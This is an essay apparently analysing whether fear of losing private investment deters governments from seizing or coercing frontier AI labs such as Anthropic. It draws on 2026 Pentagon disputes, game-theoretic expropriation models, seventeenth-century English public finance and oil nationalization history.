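# Does fear of losing investment restrain governments from seizing or coercing frontier AI labs?

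## What governments can do to AI labs, and why investors might hold them back

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on very large outside investments, so a government that seizes or coerces one lab may scare off the investors who fund the rest. Until February 2026, whether that prospect restrains governments was mostly a topic for scenario exercises. That month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded by announcing that the whole federal government would give up Anthropic's products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

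### From contract terms to ownership

Nationalization means the state takes ownership or lasting control of a company, with or without payment. Expropriation means the state takes private property, especially without full payment. Most of what a government can do to a lab is coercion short of seizure, in which it uses orders, bans, blacklisting or threats to force the company to change its conduct while the owners keep their shares.

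The mildest thing a government can do is bargain as a large customer. In February, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted two exceptions. In a dispute like this, a lab's owners keep their shares, their votes and all their other customers, but lose either the contract or some say over its terms.

Reporting duties come next. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order did not require any particular test. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his own order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government review of advanced models before release. Under such rules, owners lose only some secrecy and perhaps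 a few weeks' head start.

Blacklisting costs a lab more. A supply-chain-risk designation bars a supplier's products from US defense systems. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the government typically reserves it for companies from adversarial nations, and its use against Anthropic, an American firm, after a failed contract negotiation had no precedent. Anthropic's owners keep ownership and control of the company but lose defense sales. They could lose much more, because on a broad reading of the designation, any company that does business with the Pentagon would also have to stop using Anthropic's products (Fortune, March 2026).

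Under compelled supply, the government forces a lab to sell to it. The obvious tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies' output for national defense, and the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it. Owners would still collect revenue but lose the choice of customer and terms. It is unclear how far the government could compel a lab. A lab might supply an existing model but argue that it cannot be ordered to supply one that does not exist, such as a version retrained to stop refusing military requests.

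An export ban can restrict a lab's sales without taking shares from its owners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which drew on the company's prospectus. The government later lifted the restrictions.

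A government that takes a minority stake in a company becomes a part-owner. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Some are ordinary shares, some are warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and some are "golden" shares, which carry special powers such as a veto. The effect on other owners depends on the rights attached to the state's shares. Under the proposal that Fortune (2026) described in June, labs would hand over stock voluntarily and the returns would go to public purposes, so existing owners would give up some profit. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go well beyond a minority stake, taking half the stock of the largest AI firms as a tax and letting the government block decisions that could harm Americans.

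A government can also take control of a lab without taking its profits. This would still be a seizure, meaning that the state takes over a company's operations or assets, temporarily or permanently, against its will, but it could involve very few shares. Anthropic separates voting power from economic value to an unusual degree. A single Class T share lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and a single Class F share, which belongs to the founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, asks what would happen if the government took only those two shares. Ordinary shareholders would keep all their stock but lose the particular founders and trustees they had entrusted with the company. They might struggle to claim compensation, since Anthropic's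 legal form already lets directors put its public purpose ahead of profit.

Under full nationalization, owners lose their shares and their claim to the company's future growth. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and owners can go to court over the amount.

This order reflects how much legal control the state gains, not necessarily how much investors lose. A passive 10% government stake costs investors about a tenth of the profits, while an export ban can stop a company from selling its best product even though investors keep all their shares.

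### Control without ownership

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, predicted that Washington would stay in the middle of this range, an outcome it called soft nationalization. It reasoned that private American labs lead the field, that their work will matter a great deal for national security, and that American governments treat technological superiority as a top priority. Officials would therefore seek more and more control over the labs by adding one measure after another. The group sorted these measures into thirteen sets, from reporting rules and personnel vetting to limits on computing power and government shareholdings. Outright takeover would be a last resort, because the government mostly cares about a few things, such as cyber operations, weapons work and what reaches China, and can control those without owning the labs.

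The group gave several further reasons to doubt a takeover: a political culture that favors private competition, the size of the companies, the close ties between labs at Google or Meta and the rest of the business, and the shareholder losses and lawsuits that would follow. Fear of hurting investors was only one of these reasons.

The rival prediction was a single state-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that the government would consolidate frontier research in a project like the wartime Manhattan Project. That same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a program. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on how likely this is, but describes how it could happen. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials. An administration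 might use the first power to enlist the labs and the second to secure the supply of advanced computing, so that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. It is contested whether the Act permits this, especially without support from Congress or the courts. The labs' owners would keep their shares in this case too, so the two predictions differ more over whether competing private labs would survive than over who would own the stock.

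Critics objected at the time that the case against a takeover treated AI as a normal technology, and that officials would find ways around the legal and financial obstacles if they came to believe superintelligence was close. The group replied that political alarm takes years to build and that the government will use milder measures in the meantime. I think this only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't address whether a takeover would eventually follow.

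So far the order has held up. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the June 2026 events, expects Washington to seek visibility into what labs are building, then set conditions on training and release, then integrate the labs' operations with defense and intelligence work. It expects Washington to consider a hard takeover only if all this fails or a crisis strikes, and says soft nationalization is already under way. But a government might prefer soft means because it fears scaring off capital or simply because it has no use for the shares, and the preference alone doesn't show which.

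### The argument for restraint

Investment restraint is the claim that governments hold back from seizure or coercion because they fear losing private investment. It takes four premises:

1. Frontier labs need a continuing supply of private money.
2. Coercion raises the return that investors demand for supplying it.
3. Governments value what the money buys.
4. Officials foresee this, and hold back because of it.

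Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, still has about $131 billion, and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count from its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so it could go some time without selling more shares. But its commitments are about six times its cash, and customers or investors have to cover the difference. OpenAI seems to need investors more, since its internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

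Much of the money is debt. The research group Epoch AI describes about $15.2 billion in loans for data centers in Anthropic's buildout, with Google offering conditional support if Fluidstack, a company in the chain, stops paying rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, which suggests that labs are not desperate for cash. But the lenders are relying on a lab's promise to pay for years, and a government could leave the lab unable to keep that promise by cutting off its revenue.

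The evidence for the second premise is a proposed mechanism and some conflicting testimony. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, describes how public fights with the executive branch and the departure of senior researchers lead investors to price in political risk. They pay less per dollar of revenue, so the lab's valuation falls, its next round gets harder to raise, and the computing contracts it signed earlier start to look precarious, all before the government has seized anything. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose arguments the Foundation for American Innovation collected, warned that a supply-chain-risk designation would give investors "huge skepticism" about funding Anthropic's next round. Some investors were calmer. One fund manager told Fortune in March that he expected no real damage from losing "just one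 contract", and another expected a "net positive" from the public support Anthropic had won. Both have a stake in sounding confident, so their statements are weak evidence. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Fortune (2026) quoted after the June order, suggested that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. If investors did, valuations already reflected the risk, and each new clash would change them only a little.

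The third premise is stronger than I expected, because models become outdated quickly. In jhallard's scenario, a model that the government obtains by force falls behind the frontier within a quarter, and within a year may trail what hobbyists can run at home. A state mostly wants a lab's next model, which somebody has to fund. Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China* adds that America's lead in AI is substantially financial, resting on the world's deepest capital markets. But the premise fails for a government that wants to slow AI, since losing investment would not deter it. It also fails once private investment is gone. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a government takeover in that case.

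The fourth premise is about how officials think, and it faces an old problem. A data center is a sunk investment, meaning money already spent on assets that nobody can withdraw or move cheaply. The government has an incentive to promise investors fair treatment before they pay for it, but gains by breaking the promise afterwards. Economists call this time inconsistency, and they call the resulting shift of bargaining power from investor to state the obsolescing bargain. Investors want a credible commitment, a promise they can believe because breaking it would hurt the government or be illegal. Economists use formal models to study when a state's need for future investment can make its promises credible.

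### Four questions for each case

To find out if fear of losing investment has restrained governments in practice, we can ask the same four questions about every case, whether the property is an oilfield or a language model.

1. What did the government take, or threaten to take?
2. What did investors lose, and did new money stop?
3. Did that loss change what the government did?
4. What else could explain its restraint?

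The first is included because people use "nationalization" loosely. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, applied the word to Sanders's share tax, and hours later Trump spoke favorably of the government owning stakes in the labs.

The second has two parts, the share price and the supply of new money, and the price may drop while new money keeps arriving. The standard way to measure the effect on price is an event study, which compares a company's share price around an event with what the wider market would predict. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of a government order and the share falls 4%, the estimated effect of the order is a loss of 5.5%. The method needs a traded share and an event that investors didn't expect. Anthropic's case in June 2026 had neither, so the price evidence is weak. The Miami Herald found that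 the only market that could directly reflect the headlines about government intervention was a thin one in pre-listing stock, where a proxy contract fell about 3.7%.

Answering the third question requires looking at the order of events and at what officials themselves said, because a government that retreats after a market fall may be obeying a court order.

Governments may also hold back for four recurring reasons other than fear of losing investment: courts, politics, lack of need and lack of capacity. Lack of need can look like restraint. After the clash over Claude, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and a customer with other suppliers has little reason to seize one. Lack of capacity is an especially serious rival explanation at a frontier lab, where a few researchers can determine whether it leads or trails. California's lack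 of non-compete agreements lets those researchers leave for a competitor, so officials might hold back because a seizure would leave them with the buildings but not the staff.

The absence of a seizure is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because a threat may have been enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was privately pitching a government ownership stake to administration officials well before Sanders published his bill. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their new models, even though access is voluntary under the June order. In both cases the government has gained influence, or been offered it, without seizing anything, so it would be wrong to count those labs as proof that investors protected them. The useful cases are those where a company refuses and officials have to decide how much further to go, as they did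 in February after Anthropic refused.

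## How fear of losing investment could bind a government

### A promise worth breaking

Once investors have put in their money, a government may be tempted to break the promises it made to them. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem, called time inconsistency, arises even when officials are competent, share the public's goals and know exactly what their policies will do.

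Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society is best off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses are there, levees to protect them are worth paying for. If the government could commit to never building levees, people would stay away. But people know it will build levees once there are houses to save, so they move in. Patents raise the same problem. Once a product has been invented, the public gains if the government cancels the patent and lets everyone copy it, but if the government did this, there would soon be few new products to copy.

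Someone planning next year's policy today considers both what the policy will do next year and how expecting it changes investment now. An official who decides next year considers only the effect on that year, because the earlier investment has already happened. Kydland and Prescott prove that deciding year by year gives the best result only if expectations of future policy don't affect today's decisions, or if those decisions don't matter to society. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, because investors pay for data centers based on what they expect to earn later, and governments care whether the data centers get built.

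In 1977 some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, arguing that a tax could not affect decisions the companies had already made. Kydland and Prescott accepted this, but suspected that the companies expected such measures and were therefore already failing to invest in new sources of oil. The same reasoning applies to Senator Sanders's bill to take half the stock of the largest AI firms. It would not undo any existing data center, but it would discourage investment in new ones.

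### Reputation as a substitute for a contract

Fear of losing investment could restrain a government because it will need investors again. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) models governments that expropriate whenever they benefit from it, and investors who foresee this and change their plans to avoid it. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) models the problem as a long relationship between one foreign company and one government.

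In the model, the company decides each year how much to invest, and output depends on that investment and on luck. The government can take its agreed share of the output or confiscate all of it, and no court can stop it. If it confiscates, the company never invests there again. The government therefore keeps to the agreement only if its share this year, plus the present value of the shares it expects later, is worth at least as much as this year's entire output.

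How much the government values the later shares depends on its discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. A factor of 0.9 means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. A patient government has a factor close to 1.

In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, an investment produces nothing in half of all years and four times its square root in the other half. The efficient investment is 1, which yields 4 in a good year and an average profit of 1 a year. Even if the government is owed all the profit, its share in a good year is only 2, while it could confiscate 4. Later profits must be worth at least 2 today to deter confiscation, which requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds. A less patient government still attracts some investment, but less than the efficient amount.

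In the model, the company starts small and invests more over time. It holds back the government's share until late in the build-up, because the prospect of those payments gives the government a reason to keep its side of the deal. The company's own expected returns shrink over the years, which Thomas and Worrall (1994), the published version, connect to the obsolescing bargain. Companies do seem to invest in stages. Imperial Oil canceled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and Canada brought in a new national energy program, and later resumed it in six separate stages. AI investors can also invest in stages, since labs raise money in rounds and build data centers in phases.

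The risk of seizure is highest in good years, because there is more to confiscate. The arrangement also collapses if everyone knows when it will end. The government would seize in the last year, so the company would not invest then. The government would therefore have no future investment to lose by seizing in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

### An illustration from the government's side

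A simpler version shows what the argument depends on. The numbers in it are invented, and only their ratios matter.

Suppose that leaving a lab in private hands gives the government a benefit of b every year: taxes, access to good models, and a technological lead that somebody else pays for. Seizing the lab gives it S once, and then v in each later year, because frightened investors stop funding the rest of the industry. The government's discount factor is δ. Leaving the lab alone forever is worth b/(1 − δ), and seizing it is worth S + δv/(1 − δ). The government holds back if

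δ ≥ (S − b)/(S − v).

The same condition can be written as a rate of return. By holding back, the government gives up S − b now to keep an extra b − v each year, a yearly return of (b − v)/(S − b). It holds back if its discount rate is no higher than that return.

| Case | S | b | v | Lowest discount factor for holding back | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 12.5% |
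| Bigger prize | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 3.6% |
| State can replace most private funding | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.98 | 2.5% |
| Everything three times as large | 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.89 | 12.5% |
| Starting case, with 6 paid in compensation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% |

A government that discounts the future at 5% a year would leave the lab alone in the starting case. It would seize the lab if the prize tripled, for instance because officials came to believe that the lab's next model would decide a war. Growth of the AI industry does not by itself make seizure more tempting, because the threshold stays the same if the prize and the yearly benefits all triple. Seizure becomes more tempting when the prize grows faster than the yearly benefits.

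The higher v describes a state that can fund AI itself, or one whose remaining labs keep attracting money after the seizure. Such a government loses only 0.2 a year, which rarely outweighs a gain of 8 now. Compensation, by contrast, discourages seizure by reducing the gain. A government that expects to pay 6 may hold back even if it cares little about future investors, so its restraint would be better evidence of the courts' influence than of fear of losing investment.

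A leader may also have a shorter time horizon than the country. If a leader discounts the future at 5% a year, has a 10% chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, the effective discount factor is about 0.86, below the 0.89 of the starting case. *The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti 2018) reaches the same conclusion with a fuller model, in which higher political turnover strengthens leaders' incentive to expropriate while in power because they fear that the next leader will give their own supporters nothing.

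A race has a similar effect if the winner will no longer need investors. Suppose officials think that in five years advanced AI will pay for its own development. If they seize the lab now, they lose 1 a year for at most five years but gain a net 8 immediately, so even a perfectly patient government would seize it. If the date is uncertain, the yearly chance that private money stops mattering lowers the effective discount factor, just as the chance of losing office does.

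The model assumes that investors stay away forever, which favors the argument for restraint. If they come back after n years, the government loses at most n in the starting case, and they would have to stay away for more than eight years to deter any government that discounts the future at all. Investors would also have to trust each other not to return early. Bulow and Rogoff (1988) raise this coordination problem in *Sovereign Debt*, where each lender to a country that defaults needs to know how long the others will wait.

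A punishment also stops deterring once it has been imposed. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka after it nationalized the petrol distribution of several American oil companies. The Sri Lankan government then nationalized almost all the rest because, as Thomas and Worrall explain, it had already lost the aid. Similarly, a government that has lost its investors by seizing one lab has no more investment to lose by seizing the next.

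A government might also wait because the prize is growing, whether or not it fears losing investment. Suppose the prize will grow from 10 this year to 15 next year. Waiting a year and then seizing the lab beats seizing it now for any discount factor above about 0.57, so a government much too impatient to respect investors' property permanently would still leave the lab alone this year. From outside, this delay would look the same as restraint caused by fear of losing investment.

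### An illustration from the investor's side

How much a seizure frightens investors depends on what they hope to earn. Suppose an investor puts in $1 for a year. If the government leaves the lab alone, the investor ends the year with R on average. If the government seizes the lab, the investor gets back c. The investor wants an average of at least $1.10, which is a 10% return. With a yearly seizure risk of p, the average payoff is (1 − p)R + pc, so the investor pays in as long as

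p ≤ (R − 1.1)/(R − c).

R already accounts for the risk of ordinary business failure. A lab with a one-in-five chance of returning 15 times the money invested, and otherwise nothing, has an R of 3.

| Payoff if the government leaves the lab alone (R) | Highest acceptable risk if seizure returns $0.50 | Highest acceptable risk if seizure returns $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 95% |
| 1.3 | 25% | 67% |
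| 1.15 | 8% | 33% |

An investor who expects to triple the money will accept roughly a three-in-four chance of seizure, even if a seizure destroys half the stake. With an expected gain of 30%, the limit is one in four. Continued funding therefore doesn't show that investors think the risk is small. If their hopes for AI are high enough, the model predicts that they will keep investing after a clash between a lab and a government, almost regardless of how much they fear seizure.

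Share prices can show a rise in seizure risk that investment decisions don't. With R at 3, a rise in that risk from zero to 25% cuts the average payoff from $3 to about $2.40. A share in the lab should lose about a fifth of its value, but the investor still puts money in.

The last row of the table is closer to the position of a lender, who earns interest but doesn't share in a lab's success. Someone who stands to gain 15% can tolerate only an 8% risk of losing half. So lending for data centers should stop well before investment in shares does, unless lenders can recover most of their money by selling the buildings and chips. Compensation also matters far more to lenders than to shareholders who expect large gains. Raising the payout after seizure from $0.50 to $1 per dollar invested lifts the tolerable risk from 8% to 33% for the lender, and from 76% to 95% for the shareholder.

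*Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) models a government that sells mineral rights cheaply to foreign investors. The low price compensates them for the high risk that the government will later seize their assets, so they invest anyway. Cheap electricity or a generous defense contract could compensate an AI lab in the same way.

Taken together, the two illustrations suggest that fear of losing investment does little to restrain a government during a boom. If seizing one lab raises the risk that investors see at every other lab from 5% to 50%, those who expect to triple their money still invest, and only the more cautious ones leave. The government then loses little, so v stays close to b and the threshold for holding back rises toward 1. The prize is probably also at its largest in a boom. In a bust, investors leave whatever the government does, so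 it again has little to lose by seizing a lab. Fear of losing investment should restrain a government most between these extremes, when investors are willing to invest but could easily change their minds.

### When the government can pay for itself

Even a patient government with nervous investors may not be safe to deal with. Bulow and Rogoff disputed the common view that poor countries repay foreign loans to keep a good reputation with lenders.

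If the worst lenders can do to a country that defaults is refuse to lend to it on trust again, the country can still put money in foreign banks and bonds and buy insurance that it pays for in advance. Once its debt is as large as it will ever be relative to its future income, the country expects to pay its lenders more than it gets from them, in return for some relief in bad years. It could instead default and put the same money into foreign assets and prepaid insurance, which would give it at least as much protection with something left over. Lenders foresee this and won't let the debt get that large. The same argument applies to any positive debt, so they won't lend at all on reputation alone.

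Countries do borrow, so Bulow and Rogoff conclude that something else must support the loans, such as lenders' legal power to seize a defaulter's assets abroad or obstruct its trade. The harm those sanctions would do then limits how much a country can borrow.

Fear of losing investment can restrain a government from seizing an AI lab only if investors provide something that the government could not buy with its own money. If they provide only money, a rich state can take the lab, keep the profits that would have gone to the owners and spend them on the next model. Thomas and Worrall accept that Bulow and Rogoff's criticism would apply to their model if it described debt. The criticism does not apply because the foreign company in their model also brings technology and expertise that the country cannot get elsewhere. At a frontier lab, that expertise belongs largely to the staff, so a government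 that holds back for fear of losing it is restrained by its own lack of capacity, not by investors.

Bulow and Rogoff do allow for a wider kind of reputation. Defaulting might set off a trade war, for example, and the fear of that could support some lending. Similarly, seizing an AI lab might frighten investors in chips, drugs and power plants as well. If those losses made v equal to −1 in the starting case, the threshold for holding back would fall from 0.89 to 0.73. Fear of these wider losses may be the likeliest way for investment to restrain a government that could afford to fund AI itself, because a state can replace one industry's investors far more easily than the whole economy's.

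### Tying the government's hands

Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are hard to change. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would leave officials almost no discretion. They also pointed out that workers who controlled policy might sensibly adopt a constitution that stopped them from expropriating capitalists, because capitalists who feel safe save more, and the extra capital raises wages.

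This makes it harder to separate courts from investors as explanations for government restraint. An official who obeys such a constitution a century later may not be thinking about investors, though fear of losing them was the reason for the rule.

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can win investors' trust by behaving well for a long time or by accepting limits on his power, and that good behavior alone has seldom lasted. Their main example is seventeenth-century England, where the Stuart kings built almost no record of good behavior. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew. Charles I cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants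 had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt.

North and Weingast give two reasons why the need for future loans did not make rulers keep their promises to lenders. A king fighting for survival cares little about next year's credit, so his discount factor in the illustration is low. Rulers also turned on their lenders when a better source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. In the illustration, v had risen close to b for both kings. A government that expected AI revenue, or its own budget, to replace private investors would be in a similar position.

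The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and left the Crown unable to change the terms of its loans without Parliament. Kings could no longer fire judges who ruled against them. Parliament began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan, and from 1694 the government borrowed through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop payments if the Crown stopped paying it. The Crown had reason to accept these limits because Parliament had removed a king and could do it again, and because Parliament voted enough taxes to fund William's war with France in return for its larger role.

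Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national output to about 40%. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have lent so much more at falling rates unless they trusted the government far more than before.

Later work casts doubt on the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and that they moved together with Dutch rates. They also found that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt rose in the decades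 after the revolution. Much of the fall in interest rates may have had other causes. Sussman's *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* shows that the rate the City of London's government paid fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with rates in Amsterdam.

This evidence counts more against North and Weingast's timing than against their mechanism, since the government did borrow sixteen times as much. But it weakens the case that a new legal protection would reassure investors quickly. Japan had a similar experience in the late nineteenth century. *Institutions, reforms and country risk lessons from Japanese government debt* (Sussman and Yafeh 2000) found that most of the country's new institutions had no immediate effect on the price of its bonds in London. Adopting the gold standard and defeating Russia did more to convince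 lenders.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, offers a different objection. Most members of Parliament after 1688 were landowners, who paid the land taxes that serviced the debt and could have gained from a default. He argues that the government's creditors were safe because they belonged to the Whig party, a coalition that also agreed on religion and foreign policy. Whig landowners voted for the creditors' interests and got the creditors' support on other matters.

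Stasavage tests this by looking at changes of government. The rival Tory party took over the ministry in 1710 and won a landslide that October. Bank of England stock fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government soon had to pay much more to borrow. In 1711 it turned short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without asking the creditors. Its borrowing rates dropped after the Whigs returned to power in 1714–15. A war had also just ended, but Stasavage notes that rates fell below those of earlier peacetime years. He estimates that from 1690 to 1730 the government paid about two percentage points less in interest when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did, though this estimate rests on a small number of loans.

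Parliament had the same veto in 1709 and 1711, but different people held it. France came close to a more extreme case in 1715, when one plan to limit the king's power aimed to make it easier to repudiate his debts. A requirement that Congress approve any seizure would protect investors in AI labs only about as much as Congress supported them, and some members, such as Senator Sanders, might not.

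## Oil and mining nationalizations

Governments have taken oil fields and mines from private companies hundreds of times, so these industries offer much more evidence than AI does about whether fear of losing investment restrains governments. Many of the owners were foreigners who could expect little help from local courts or voters, which makes it easier to see how far governments' need for future investment protected them.

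### How the bargain shifts at an oil field

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in 1971, mainly with foreign oil and mining companies in mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a foreign company is considering exploring for oil in a country that has never produced any. Each search costs $100 million and one in five succeeds, so the company spends an average of $500 million to find a field. Developing the field costs another $1 billion. The field then earns $350 million a year, after running costs, for fifteen years. The company wants a 10% return.

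To recover $1.5 billion over fifteen years at 10%, the company needs about $197 million a year, or 56% of the profit, so at this point the government can demand at most 44%. Once the company has found oil, it can't get the exploration money back, so it will develop the field if it can recover the $1 billion it has yet to spend. Once the wells and pipelines are in place, it will keep pumping for almost any share, because it would get nothing by walking away.

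| Stage | Money the company has yet to spend | Share of profit it needs | Most the government can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploration | $1.5 billion | 56% | 44% |
| After the discovery | $1 billion | 38% | 62% |
| After construction | Nothing | Just above zero | Nearly everything |

The government's position also improves in ways the table leaves out. At the start, the company has the engineers and the customers, and it can choose another country. A few years later, everyone knows the field is good and local staff have learned to run it. The original terms look scandalous to voters, who see one rich field but not the four failed searches that its profits have to cover. A government may then raise the royalty, later demand a shareholding, and finally take the field.

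A company can slow its loss of bargaining power by keeping control of something the government still needs. In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) distinguish what a foreign investor provides once, such as training for local workers, from what it must keep supplying, such as specialized parts or its managers' skills. Seizing a project is much less profitable if it depends on continuing supplies that the country can't get elsewhere. A company also regains some bargaining power when a field needs an expensive expansion, at least until the company has paid for it.

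### Kobrin's counts

Stephen Kobrin counted how often developing countries expropriated foreign firms. He defined one "act" as the forced sale or loss of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. His totals therefore don't measure how much governments took, since Sri Lanka's taking of 233 tea estates counts the same as Peru's taking of a single huge oil company. By his count, acts rose from fewer than a dozen a year in the early 1960s to 83 in 1975, then fell below 20 a year by the end of the decade. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, extended the count and found that the decline continued.

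A small group of governments carried out most expropriations. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) found that 28 of more than 300 regimes in 79 countries were responsible for 374 of the 598 expropriations between 1960 and 1985. Most of the 28 had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and they saw contracts signed by their predecessors as illegitimate. Fear of losing investment cannot restrain a government that wants the investors to leave, as in Iran, where the revolutionaries wanted the Shah's foreign allies out of the country whatever the damage to the economy.

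Kobrin suggested four reasons for the decline:

1. By 1976 governments had already taken nearly all the most sensitive industries, such as mining and oil.
2. Memories of colonial rule were fading, and attitudes to foreign companies had become more practical.
3. Governments had acquired the skilled staff to control foreign companies through regulation.
4. The oil shocks and rising debts had left countries in greater need of outside capital.

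Only the fourth reason involves fear of losing investment. Kobrin gave the most weight to the third, that a state able to regulate and tax a company effectively has less need to own it. The first reason also weakens the case for crediting investors with the decline, because it implies that seizures stopped partly because nothing was left to seize.

Kennedy accepted the first three reasons with some changes but doubted the fourth. He argued that resentment of dependence on foreigners had driven the earlier seizures, so greater dependence on foreign capital might delay the next wave but could also provoke it. He thought Argentina was taking a particular risk in the early 1990s by preparing to sell YPF, its national oil company. Minor replied in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity* that a new wave would require foreigners to regain control of sensitive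 industries and privatization to fail badly. He considered the second unlikely. Kennedy was right about YPF, though no wave of seizures on the scale of the 1970s has followed.

Some seizures were expected. In August 1969 President Kaunda of Zambia invited the foreign copper companies to sell the state 51% of their shares. Minor recounts that several company officials had discussed a hypothetical takeover scheme the previous December and raised technical questions without objecting to the idea. An event study of the August announcement would probably understate investors' losses, because shareholders would already have priced in part of them.

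### High prices and weak checks on rulers

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that oil nationalizations around the world between 1960 and 2006 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This pattern differs from the usual account, noted by Duncan (2006) in *Price or politics?*, which blames expropriations on political and economic crises.

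In one model of a government dealing over time with a foreign-owned oil company, the government nationalizes when the oil price is high, even though doing so is wasteful. The repeated model in the previous section suggests why. A temporary price spike increases what the government can seize today by much more than it increases the taxes it would collect in later years.

They measured institutions in two ways: how tightly a country's political system constrains its chief executive, and how democratic the country is. Both measures come from Polity IV, a dataset that scores political systems year by year. In their VoxEU summary, they report that the results hold for both measures, and also with country fixed effects, which in effect compare each country with itself in other years. The same country was more likely to expropriate when its institutions were weaker, so the finding doesn't simply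 reflect permanent differences between, say, Norway and Venezuela.

This still doesn't prove that weak checks cause nationalization. A coup can remove the checks and bring nationalists to power at the same time, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of those two changes.

Earlier research gave more weight to economic trouble. Minor reran a study of fifty developing countries between 1968 and 1976 and found that political violence explained at most 6.5% of the differences in how much foreign investment they seized. The strongest factor in the original study was economic failure, measured by the instability of a country's export earnings. Export earnings become unstable in booms as well as slumps, so that result may be closer to the finding about oil prices than it appears.

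Tomz and Wright offer a way to explain why governments seize companies in both slumps and booms. A leader who badly wants to avoid lean years will seize them in a slump, out of desperation, while one who doesn't mind risk will do so in a boom, when there is more to take. The surge of seizures in the 1970s looks mostly like the second kind because it came during a commodity boom, although it began before prices took off.

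### Whether investors stayed away

If seizing companies ruined a government's reputation with all investors, the government would have no reason to keep repaying its loans and would default at the same time. Tomz and Wright tested this against data on expropriations and defaults from 1929 to 2004. Their broad definition of expropriation includes forced sales and forced changes to contracts, even where the government paid compensation.

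Government defaults peaked in the 1930s and 1980s, and expropriations in the 1970s. One explanation is that punishment comes mainly from the kind of investor harmed, so taking a company's oil field does little to deter banks from lending. Another is that governments took what was available. Foreigners owned relatively more companies in the 1970s and held relatively more loans in the 1980s.

The data do show some sign of lasting reputations. Nearly 70% of countries either did both at some point or did neither, and a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Argentina and Venezuela had each done both before the cases described below.

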